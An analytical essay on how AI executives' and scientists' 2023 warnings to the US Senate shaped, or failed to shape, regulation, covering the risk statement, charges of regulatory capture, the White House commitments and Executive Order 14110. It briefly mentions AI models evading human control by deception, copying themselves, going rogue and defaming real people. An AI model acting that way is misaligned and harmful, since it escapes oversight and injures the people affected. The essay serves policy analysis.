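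Kennedy's exchange with Altman contains the plainest deference in the transcript. After hearing the three rules, Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer them, which would have meant running the body that licensed his own company. "I love my current job," Altman replied, to laughter. Kennedy then asked whether other people would be qualified, and accepted Altman's offer to send recommendations. Because the job would exist only if Congress made rules to administer, the exchange points more towards regulatory capture than towards having no regulator. But Kennedy was not committed to regulation. He had asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by rushing in.

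Other senators praised Altman personally. Cory Booker of New Jersey called him "a bit of a unicorn", invited him to explain why OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and said he found Altman's values compelling. Blumenthal contrasted him with industries that favour rules in general but oppose every specific one, and sensed a willingness to take part that was "genuine and authentic". Marcus also vouched for Altman's sincerity. Neither Booker nor Blumenthal said that this trust reduced the need for law, though on the reassurance reading it should. Booker said that most industries resist even reasonable regulation and that Congress needed to create enforceable safety rules. Blumenthal did say in his opening remarks that the industry need not wait for Congress, and hoped for voluntary action, but in the same remarks he proposed mandatory testing and legal liability.

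Hawley took the dangers seriously but distrusted the idea of an agency to address them, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. He proposed that Congress instead give anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue the company. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, but agreed that clearer laws would be good.

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but this more drastic remedy got little support at the hearing. Altman told Hawley that audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar-clock pause", and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter, preferred limits on releasing systems to very large numbers of people. Altman's licensing plan may have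 made a pause seem unnecessary, but the senators gave other reasons. Blumenthal said that foreign adversaries would not stop, and Booker said that nobody could enforce a pause.

Much of the appetite for rules came from regret over social media rather than from Altman. Durbin, Blumenthal, Graham and Chris Coons of Delaware all cited the failure to regulate social media, which they did not want to repeat. Altman's testimony did remove one familiar objection, that the industry could not live with regulation. Catastrophe did not dominate every senator's view of the hearing. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from Senator Hawley's office, had election integrity and company liability in its headline.

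### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published a fuller proposal by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. *Governance of superintelligence* dealt with systems far more capable than even AGI. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023.

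They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. They also proposed an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, with power over any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deployed their models. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the measures such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then write those measures into law. Finally, they proposed more research on how to make superintelligence safe.

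The post exempted everything below a significant capability threshold. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* summarised this part as a plea not to micromanage lesser systems with licences or audits, so that innovation could continue. Altman and his colleagues judged the risks of existing models to be in line with those of other internet technologies. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since small developers have little money for audits and a model that can't do great harm doesn't need one. But the exemption also covered every product OpenAI then sold, so the company could fully support the plan without giving up any revenue that year. In CSET's terms, it was offering an instalment cost, but no date had been set for the first instalment.

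The post also explained why OpenAI would keep building AI. Altman and colleagues argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because the benefits were so large, the cost was falling and more developers were joining in. Even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it, they wrote, so "we have to get it right". A legislator who accepted this argument would consider supervision instead of prohibition. That could lead to a powerful inspectorate, or to years of waiting for an international body that no single legislature could create.

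### The risk statement

The Center for AI Safety published the risk statement eight days later, on 30 May. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The only other text was a short preface, which explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the signatures would show how many experts shared that concern.

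More than 350 people had signed the statement when it was published, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks with Yann LeCun of Meta, who did not sign. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

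David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, had suggested limiting the text to one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said they kept it short because experts who agreed about the danger disagreed about the remedies. He thought a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message.

Leaving out any demand helped the risk statement win the signatures of all three company leaders, none of whom had signed the pause letter, which contained one. Their names appeared beside those of academics who had no product to sell, which made it harder to dismiss the worry as a fringe belief or a marketing line. Researchers who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule could now see that Hinton and Bengio had signed, and politicians could cite the sentence without endorsing any bill.

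The one-sentence risk statement proposed nothing that legislators could vote on. Someone who wanted to halt frontier development could sign it, and so could someone who planned to train a larger model the following month. It did not specify whether governments or companies should reduce the risk, although its comparison with nuclear war and pandemics suggests a job for governments. Signing was also not a "costly signal" in CSET's sense, because the signatories had made no promise they could break. An executive's signature was therefore weak evidence that the executive would accept a binding rule, though it was better evidence that the fear was respectable, since so many people with different interests had signed.

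### Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023, this time with Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All three had signed the risk statement. The transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), records a much more direct discussion of catastrophe than the one in May. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* remarks on how much of the hearing concerned existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

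Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term and spent his opening statement on the medium-term ones, which he thought were both severe and near. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. He explained that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, which protects the public. AI tools could already fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued in a straight line, AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He said that Anthropic had briefed government officials, who found the results disquieting, and that private action would not be enough.

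This warning was easier to check than Altman's. It described a mechanism, rested on a study that officials could question, and gave a date by which others could judge it. The forecast held up fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make such a weapon. Such help would fall short of filling in every missing step, but the release came within the period Amodei had named.

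Amodei made three recommendations. The government should secure the supply chain for AI, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. It should require new, more powerful models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and by national security experts in government. And it should fund research on measurement, because nobody yet knew how to find all of a model's dangerous abilities in advance. Without good measurement, he warned, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He had no preference between creating a new agency and extending the powers of existing ones, as long as the government acted fast. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

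The scientists' proposals overlapped heavily with those of the executives.

| Witness | Before release | Who would enforce it | If a model proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (May) | Licence above a capability threshold, safety tests, independent audits | A new agency | The agency withdraws the licence |
| Amodei (July) | Safety tests, some by outside and government experts | New or existing agencies | Recall or modification |
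| Bengio (July) | Licences, independent audits, restrictions on systems with unacceptable risk | A single national agency, coordinating with other countries | Legal liability |
| Russell (July) | Licences and third-party tests | A national agency and an international body | Compulsory recall |

Altman had asked for a more powerful institution than Amodei did, and one closer to what the scientists wanted. Russell differed most from both executives on how to treat products already on the market. He wanted regulators to recall any system that broke the rules and keep it off the market until its developer could show that the failure would never recur. The violations ranged from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Chatbots were already defaming people, and Marcus had told the May hearing about one that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Russell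 accepted that a recall could put a company out of business and thought this would give developers a strong reason to understand their own systems. He said the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was no excuse.

In his written statement, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) describes the central problem as how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. At the hearing, he argued for mathematical guarantees of safety where possible. Bengio wanted spending on safety to match spending on capability, and estimated that the right regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of 100. He thought nonprofit laboratories should develop defences against rogue AI because the profit motive did not belong in that work.

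The witnesses also agreed that it would become dangerous for developers to release very capable models for anyone to download and alter. Amodei said that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user who abuses it, but can do neither after an open release. Limits on open releases would have done Anthropic little harm, since it did not release its models this way and its rival Meta did. Bengio, however, had advocated open source throughout his scientific career. Advice is more credible when it goes against the adviser's known leanings, so his support for limits should have counted for more with the senators than Amodei's.

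Bengio also reminded the senators of Altman's warning in May that the technology could go "quite wrong", though Bengio's version was "terribly wrong". If warnings from company leaders spurred regulation, we would expect people with no stake in a company to cite its chief executive when calling for licences, as Bengio did.

### What the July senators did with the warnings

Blumenthal treated the testimony as a reason to legislate, telling the witnesses that their warning should push Congress to create a body that would set standards and research countermeasures. The White House had just obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, which Blumenthal praised as a start but called "unspecific and unenforceable". He used them to argue for a binding rule, saying that they showed his goals were achievable and, later, that the government could not rely on private companies to police themselves.

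Blumenthal similarly deferred to Anthropic's expertise. Anthropic had hired leading biosecurity specialists to test its model, and Blumenthal understood that another company had given the same task to graduate students. He asked Amodei whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei endorsed a high level of expertise but cared more that regulators be able to revise the tests as they learned. Blumenthal was treating Amodei as a trusted expert and relying on that trust to draft a legal requirement.

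Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. He said "No", and she concluded that Congress would have to mandate a structure. Hawley questioned Amodei mainly as an interested party. He got Amodei to confirm that Google had reportedly invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10%, and when Amodei described training his models to behave ethically, Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. For Hawley, the true nightmare was a few corporations with the power of governments. His office's summary, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists supply chains, offshored jobs and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms as the subjects he raised.

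Only five senators attended in July, compared with thirteen in May, so the more explicit warning reached fewer of them. The July hearing was poorly timed, though, because many members were flying back to Washington that afternoon.

Blumenthal's views changed between the two hearings. In May he had taken a remark about humanity's survival to be about jobs, but in July he spoke of possible human extinction and noted that many more experts than the three in front of him had raised it, which was true largely because of the risk statement. He had also warned in May that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked resources. By July he said he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory body. Earlier witnesses had told the subcommittee that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from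 liability for what users post, should not protect AI companies, and Blumenthal said he and Hawley had introduced a bill to that effect "based on that feedback".

This is the strongest sign in either transcript that testimony influenced a lawmaker, but the executives deserve only part of the credit. Altman had told Graham that OpenAI did not claim Section 230's protection, a concession that could cost it money in court, but Montgomery and Marcus had supported liability too. Marcus had also called for an agency, as Bengio and Russell later did. When Blumenthal explained his alarm in July, he began with people in Connecticut, who kept telling him that AI was "scary", and said the witnesses' testimony had reinforced those fears.

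## The charge that the warnings were marketing or a bid for favourable rules

Blumenthal thought Altman's openness to regulation was genuine. Many commentators did not, and some had said so before the hearing. Critics of the warnings tend to combine three accusations: that talk of doom advertises the product, that it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, and that it builds support for rules that small rivals and open models can't meet. These accusations differ, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

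### Fear as advertising

In *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published in the Los Angeles Times about six weeks before Altman testified, the columnist Brian Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him. He argued that fear doesn't scare off customers when a company is selling power. In his account, ordinary users try a service that might supposedly unravel the world because they are curious, and businesses, which he expected to bring in most of the money, buy it because they fear their competitors will. He drew on the historian David Noble, who found that managers' fear of missing out had driven much of the industrial automation of the 1970s and 1980s, whether or not the machines proved useful.

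Merchant also cited OpenAI's conduct, arguing that people who were really worried would not attach the technology to a search engine that billions could use. Altman said OpenAI released early so that it could make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". A company that simply wanted to sell could give the same reason as one that sincerely believed it, so the early release doesn't show whether the warnings were sincere.

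The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared warnings about AI to a street fighter shouting "hold me back!" so that onlookers will think him dangerous. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted the line in its report on the risk statement, but the longer passage in CXOToday's *Advanced AI and Extinction Risk* shows that Rushkoff was writing about the March pause letter, which none of the three company leaders had signed. The comparison fits Elon Musk better, because he did sign the letter and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) noted reports that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT. Rushkoff told Popular Science that most of the people behind the risk statement "mean well."

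If warning of catastrophe helped sell AI, the leaders of the companies with the most AI to sell would be expected to do it, but most have not. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Partial exceptions include Sundar Pichai of Google, who said in 2023 that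 humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the risk statement. But as of December 2024, Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had said outright that AI threatened human survival.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide sales campaign. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because dramatic claims help a young company looking for investors and researchers more than they help Microsoft. Still, Merchant's theory predicts that a company will talk more about danger as it turns to corporate customers, and for a while the opposite happened. In November 2023 Altman, whose 2015 warning about superhuman machines Blumenthal had quoted that May, said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay on the future named only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs.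 A month later Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how good a world with AI could be. A cynic can reply that warnings of doom had become a liability once lawmakers started drafting bills.

By 2026 some of Amodei's critics were making nearly the opposite complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that one critic blamed him for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres, and worried about the effect on business. A warning could still be good advertising for Anthropic while hurting everyone else, but its commercial value is then much less obvious than Merchant supposed.

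### Attention to present harms

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and they objected. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and steered discussion towards imagined digital minds. They attributed AI's harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the summary in the Distributed AI Research Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have,"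 Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The argument is partly that committees have limited time for hearings, so time spent on rogue superintelligence is lost to issues such as biased software and underpaid data workers. It is also that locating the danger in a future machine with its own goals makes the company look like a protector rather than the party responsible for harm from the products it sells now.

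Gebru and her co-authors were criticising the pause letter, but others soon made the same accusation against the company leaders. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the same institute, told Popular Science that the risk statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and listed exploited labour, stolen data and the use of natural resources among the harms it obscured. Bender was still making the case in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies were in effect saying "look over here", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

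Hendrycks, whose center published the risk statement, replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't show that legislators can or will attend to both present harms and catastrophic risks. The May 2023 hearing is better evidence, since most of it was about present harms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, make the opposite complaint. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Altman's 2015 warning with his 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he listed his concerns as privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. Extinction was not on that list, which counts against the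 charge that he was using it to distract Congress. Extinction warnings could still have distracted lawmakers later, when staff decided which bills to draft, and researchers have since run experiments to test whether such warnings distract the public.

### Rules that burden rivals

The accusation that bore most directly on legislation came from two prominent computer scientists in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and teaches at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that licensing AI was a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he said he favoured thoughtful regulation, but believed some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he describes that fear as a weapon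 for lobbyists.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" in a post that Futurism quoted. His charge against the academics Hinton and Bengio, both Turing Award winners, was different. In a fuller copy of the post, in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he wrote that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. This matches Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists, with Hinton and Bengio as the Baptists. LeCun accepted some regulation, and counted rules on products among the forces he trusted to keep AI safe.

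A licensing scheme can favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an audit costs $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, while one with $5 million spends 40%. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require.

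Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. Unlike a developer that keeps its weights private, they can't obey an order to withdraw a dangerous model, because copies are already on other people's computers. The safety argument that Amodei put to the Senate in July 2023 rests on this fact. But companies with closed models also stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Nobody can therefore tell from the argument alone whether public safety or commercial advantage motivates the speaker.

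Hassabis denied the accusation in a CNBC interview carried by NBC Chicago (*Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*), but a denial is easy to make. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more useful answer after David Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" in October 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to The Decoder, Clark argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. Thresholds deal with the audit problem for small firms, but they don't help a developer that is large enough to exceed them and wants to publish its weights, as Meta did when LeCun worked there.

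LeCun's employer therefore had its own stake in the dispute. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described technology leaders who called for regulation while lobbying for rules that suited them, and who disagreed about what those rules should be. The two camps have since become harder to tell apart. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), in July 2026 Google and OpenAI joined Meta and Microsoft in signing a letter supporting open-weight models, which Huang had promoted. That same week, OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

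Regulatory capture may not require a plan. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn for help to those who have it, mostly the dominant companies. Kennedy's question about whether Altman could run the licensing agency fits this account better than a deliberate plan. Although it opposes a central AI regulator, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

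### What policy experts saw

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 anonymous interviews that Wei conducted in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee described the policy goals of AI companies, then looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most.

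| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer discussion towards certain problems, or promote their own practices as the default rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials in private or at dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their systems or publicise only flattering ones |
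| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' expertise or want to be near them |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and events |

Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, so the term covers lobbying for either weak or strict rules. Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted this was happening. One said developers did not yet have enough of an AI business to want protection for it. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The former staffer, however, described something close to Ng's accusation, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that it spends little more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up.

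The interviews support the reassurance reading more. Some interviewees feared that companies' own safety policies, and their voluntary commitments to the White House, would set the agenda for regulation and persuade policymakers that developers were being thoughtful. One said that elected officials may echo an executive's views to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But some executives reassured officials without giving a warning. Those who opposed regulation told them that people who actually build AI understand it and so aren't afraid of it.

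These counts show how many interviews included someone naming a channel as important, and they don't measure its effect on any law. The sample was not random, and showing interviewees a list of channels probably prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured yet. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate accusations of capture are sincere, including LeCun's.

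A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, coded 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of tactics that can enable capture. The arguments that most often accompanied these tactics were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The list of tactics includes hyping technology and posing as a guardian of safety, so the researchers don't dismiss the critics' suspicions. The coding was difficult, and the two people who read each article chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. Even so, in both studies the industry appears to put more effort into resisting rules than into scaring legislators into writing them.

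### Motives and the truth of the danger

David Krueger, who had suggested keeping the risk statement to one sentence, later told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that it was "demonstrably false" to call extinction risk a corporate publicity stunt. The concern is decades old, he said in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, and predates OpenAI and Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they warned Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI and that, before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against his push to build ever larger models. This history refutes the claim that the companies invented the danger, but they may still have found it useful later. Krueger acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

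Krueger also offered an explanation for why they warn about AI and keep building it. He said they are frightened of what they are a few years from making and would like something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anything can. If he is right, their calls for regulation could be sincere but half-hearted, since few people fight hard for a law they think is hopeless.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether a machine smarter than people would be safe, and that anyone who wants to know has to study the technology. They accept that the executives' motives are slight evidence of how far to trust them. That evidence may matter a good deal to a legislator who has to rely on testimony.

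### When lawmakers believe the charge

The claims that the warnings spurred regulation and that they reassured lawmakers both depend on lawmakers taking the speaker at least somewhat seriously. If lawmakers are cynical enough about the speaker's motives, a warning can leave them less concerned than if the speaker had said nothing.

The imaginary lawmaker starts with a 0.30 estimate that the danger is grave. She might decide that companies with an unremarkable product need publicity most, so that a warning has a probability of 0.8 if the danger is not grave and only 0.6 if it is. A warning then lowers her estimate to 0.18 divided by 0.74, or about 0.24. Her case for outside rules depends on the probability that the danger is grave and the developers could not manage it by themselves. If she still sees a 0.2 chance that they could manage a grave danger, that probability falls from 0.24 to 0.19.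 She may also trust the developers less, which would raise it again, but it returns only to 0.24 even if she concludes that they could not manage a grave danger at all.

Few legislators are likely to dismiss the danger itself as marketing. They may more easily become suspicious of the proposed rules, because a lawmaker can believe the warnings about biological weapons and still vote against a licensing rule that she thinks Anthropic wants for commercial reasons. People with nothing to sell can also come under suspicion, as Hinton and Bengio did when LeCun said they were supplying ammunition.

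Critics have made the charge directly to legislators. After Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that hackers had used its AI, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun responded by publicly accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would disadvantage open models. Murphy had voiced alarm about AI before, tweeting in March 2023 that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. Merchant cited the tweet as an example of how far the hype had reached.

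Some people who distrust the companies still want the law to constrain them. Hawley, who also feared regulatory capture, preferred to let injured people sue. Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulators to act on existing harms. A lawmaker persuaded by either could reject everything Altman asked for in 2023 and still vote for a binding rule that OpenAI would like much less.

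## How governments responded in 2023

By the end of 2023 the United States had ordered developers of future frontier models to report to the government, Britain had a public body that tested models, and the European Union had agreed on the outline of a law. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had read out the risk statement in major speeches. But the three governments had started with different plans, and some of their work in 2023 had begun before the executives gave their warnings.

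### Promises at the White House

On 4 May 2023, twelve days before Altman testified to the Senate, the White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibilities. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, announced eight voluntary commitments. The main one was red-teaming, in which testers from inside and outside a company attack a model to see what harm it could do. The text, which OpenAI published in full, lists risks to test for, including help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect their unreleased model weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do.

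Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House also described them as a stopgap. In its fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it said that an executive order was on the way and that the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation.

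Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the companies' voluntary commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulations, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Ee and O'Brien (2023) were less sure. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, they wrote that the commitments might turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". They also noted that the text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find something alarming in its tests and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

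Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. Nine more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 16. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

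Some of those zeros are probably unfair. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for keeping quiet about its security. A few of the signatories hardly develop models. But no official was responsible for checking compliance, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed what the companies did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the six highest scorers, as one would expect if their leaders were sincere. But the other three were Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose chief executives had not signed the risk statement. Size could also explain the scores, since large companies have more staff to write the documents that earned points.

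### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the promised order on 30 October 2023. The opening of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers and stifled competition as well as national security. Gebru and her co-authors had feared that talk of catastrophe would push such subjects aside, but it did not do so in this order.

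The part on the most capable models is much closer to the executives' warnings. It covers "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to pose one. The order's examples include both misuse and loss of control. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception.

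Biden instructed the Commerce Department to make developers of such models report:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were guarding them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until the department chose a different threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report those too. A cluster running constantly at that speed would pass the 10^26 threshold in just under 12 days, though real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

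*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that the duty covered only systems more advanced than any that existed. So the order, like the July promises, did not restrict anything the companies were selling. The exemption would not have lasted, though. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the most capable models was growing fourfold each year.

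The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. This made reporting legally binding, unlike the companies' promises in July. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that Congress had written the act for concrete problems of supply and production, and that parts of the order exceeded the president's authority.

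The reporting section gave the government no power to delay or forbid a model. Developers had to share the results of any tests they ran, but they did not have to run particular ones. On this point the order was weaker than what either Altman or Amodei had asked the Senate for. It was closer to Amodei's proposals on measurement. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red-teaming and the Energy Department to build tools for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical dangers in models. He also called for a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction that would recommend ways to regulate the models concerned. Anthropic had briefed officials on its biology study, so Amodei's warning may have contributed to the order's emphasis on biology. But biosecurity specialists had been raising the same concern, and the order does not show who influenced its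 drafters.

Any president can rescind an executive order. The Biden administration called on Congress to write its own policies, but Congress did not, and Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The voluntary commitments remained in place because they contained nothing a president could repeal. Trump's own order on frontier models, signed in June 2026, explicitly ruled out licensing and preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

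### A licensing plan and a series of forums

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for legislation, the closest Congress came to what Altman had asked for. CSET lists the framework's five aims: a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework would let the oversight body audit any company that applied for a licence and let people sue AI companies that had harmed them.

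Altman, Bengio and Russell all supported licensing AI models, but Altman wanted licences only for future systems. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's announcement, quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), gave GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, as an example of a model that would need a licence. Of all the American responses that year, this is the best evidence that warnings spurred demands for restriction.

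Hawley also changed his position. In May he distrusted the idea of an agency, but four months later he endorsed a new oversight body. The testimony in between may have persuaded him. He may equally have accepted Blumenthal's regulator in return for the right to sue, the remedy he had wanted from the start.

Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal called the framework a blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections" and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. Congress never enacted it, so the companies never had to decide whether to support it, and it is unknown whether OpenAI would have supported a statute that required a licence for GPT-4.

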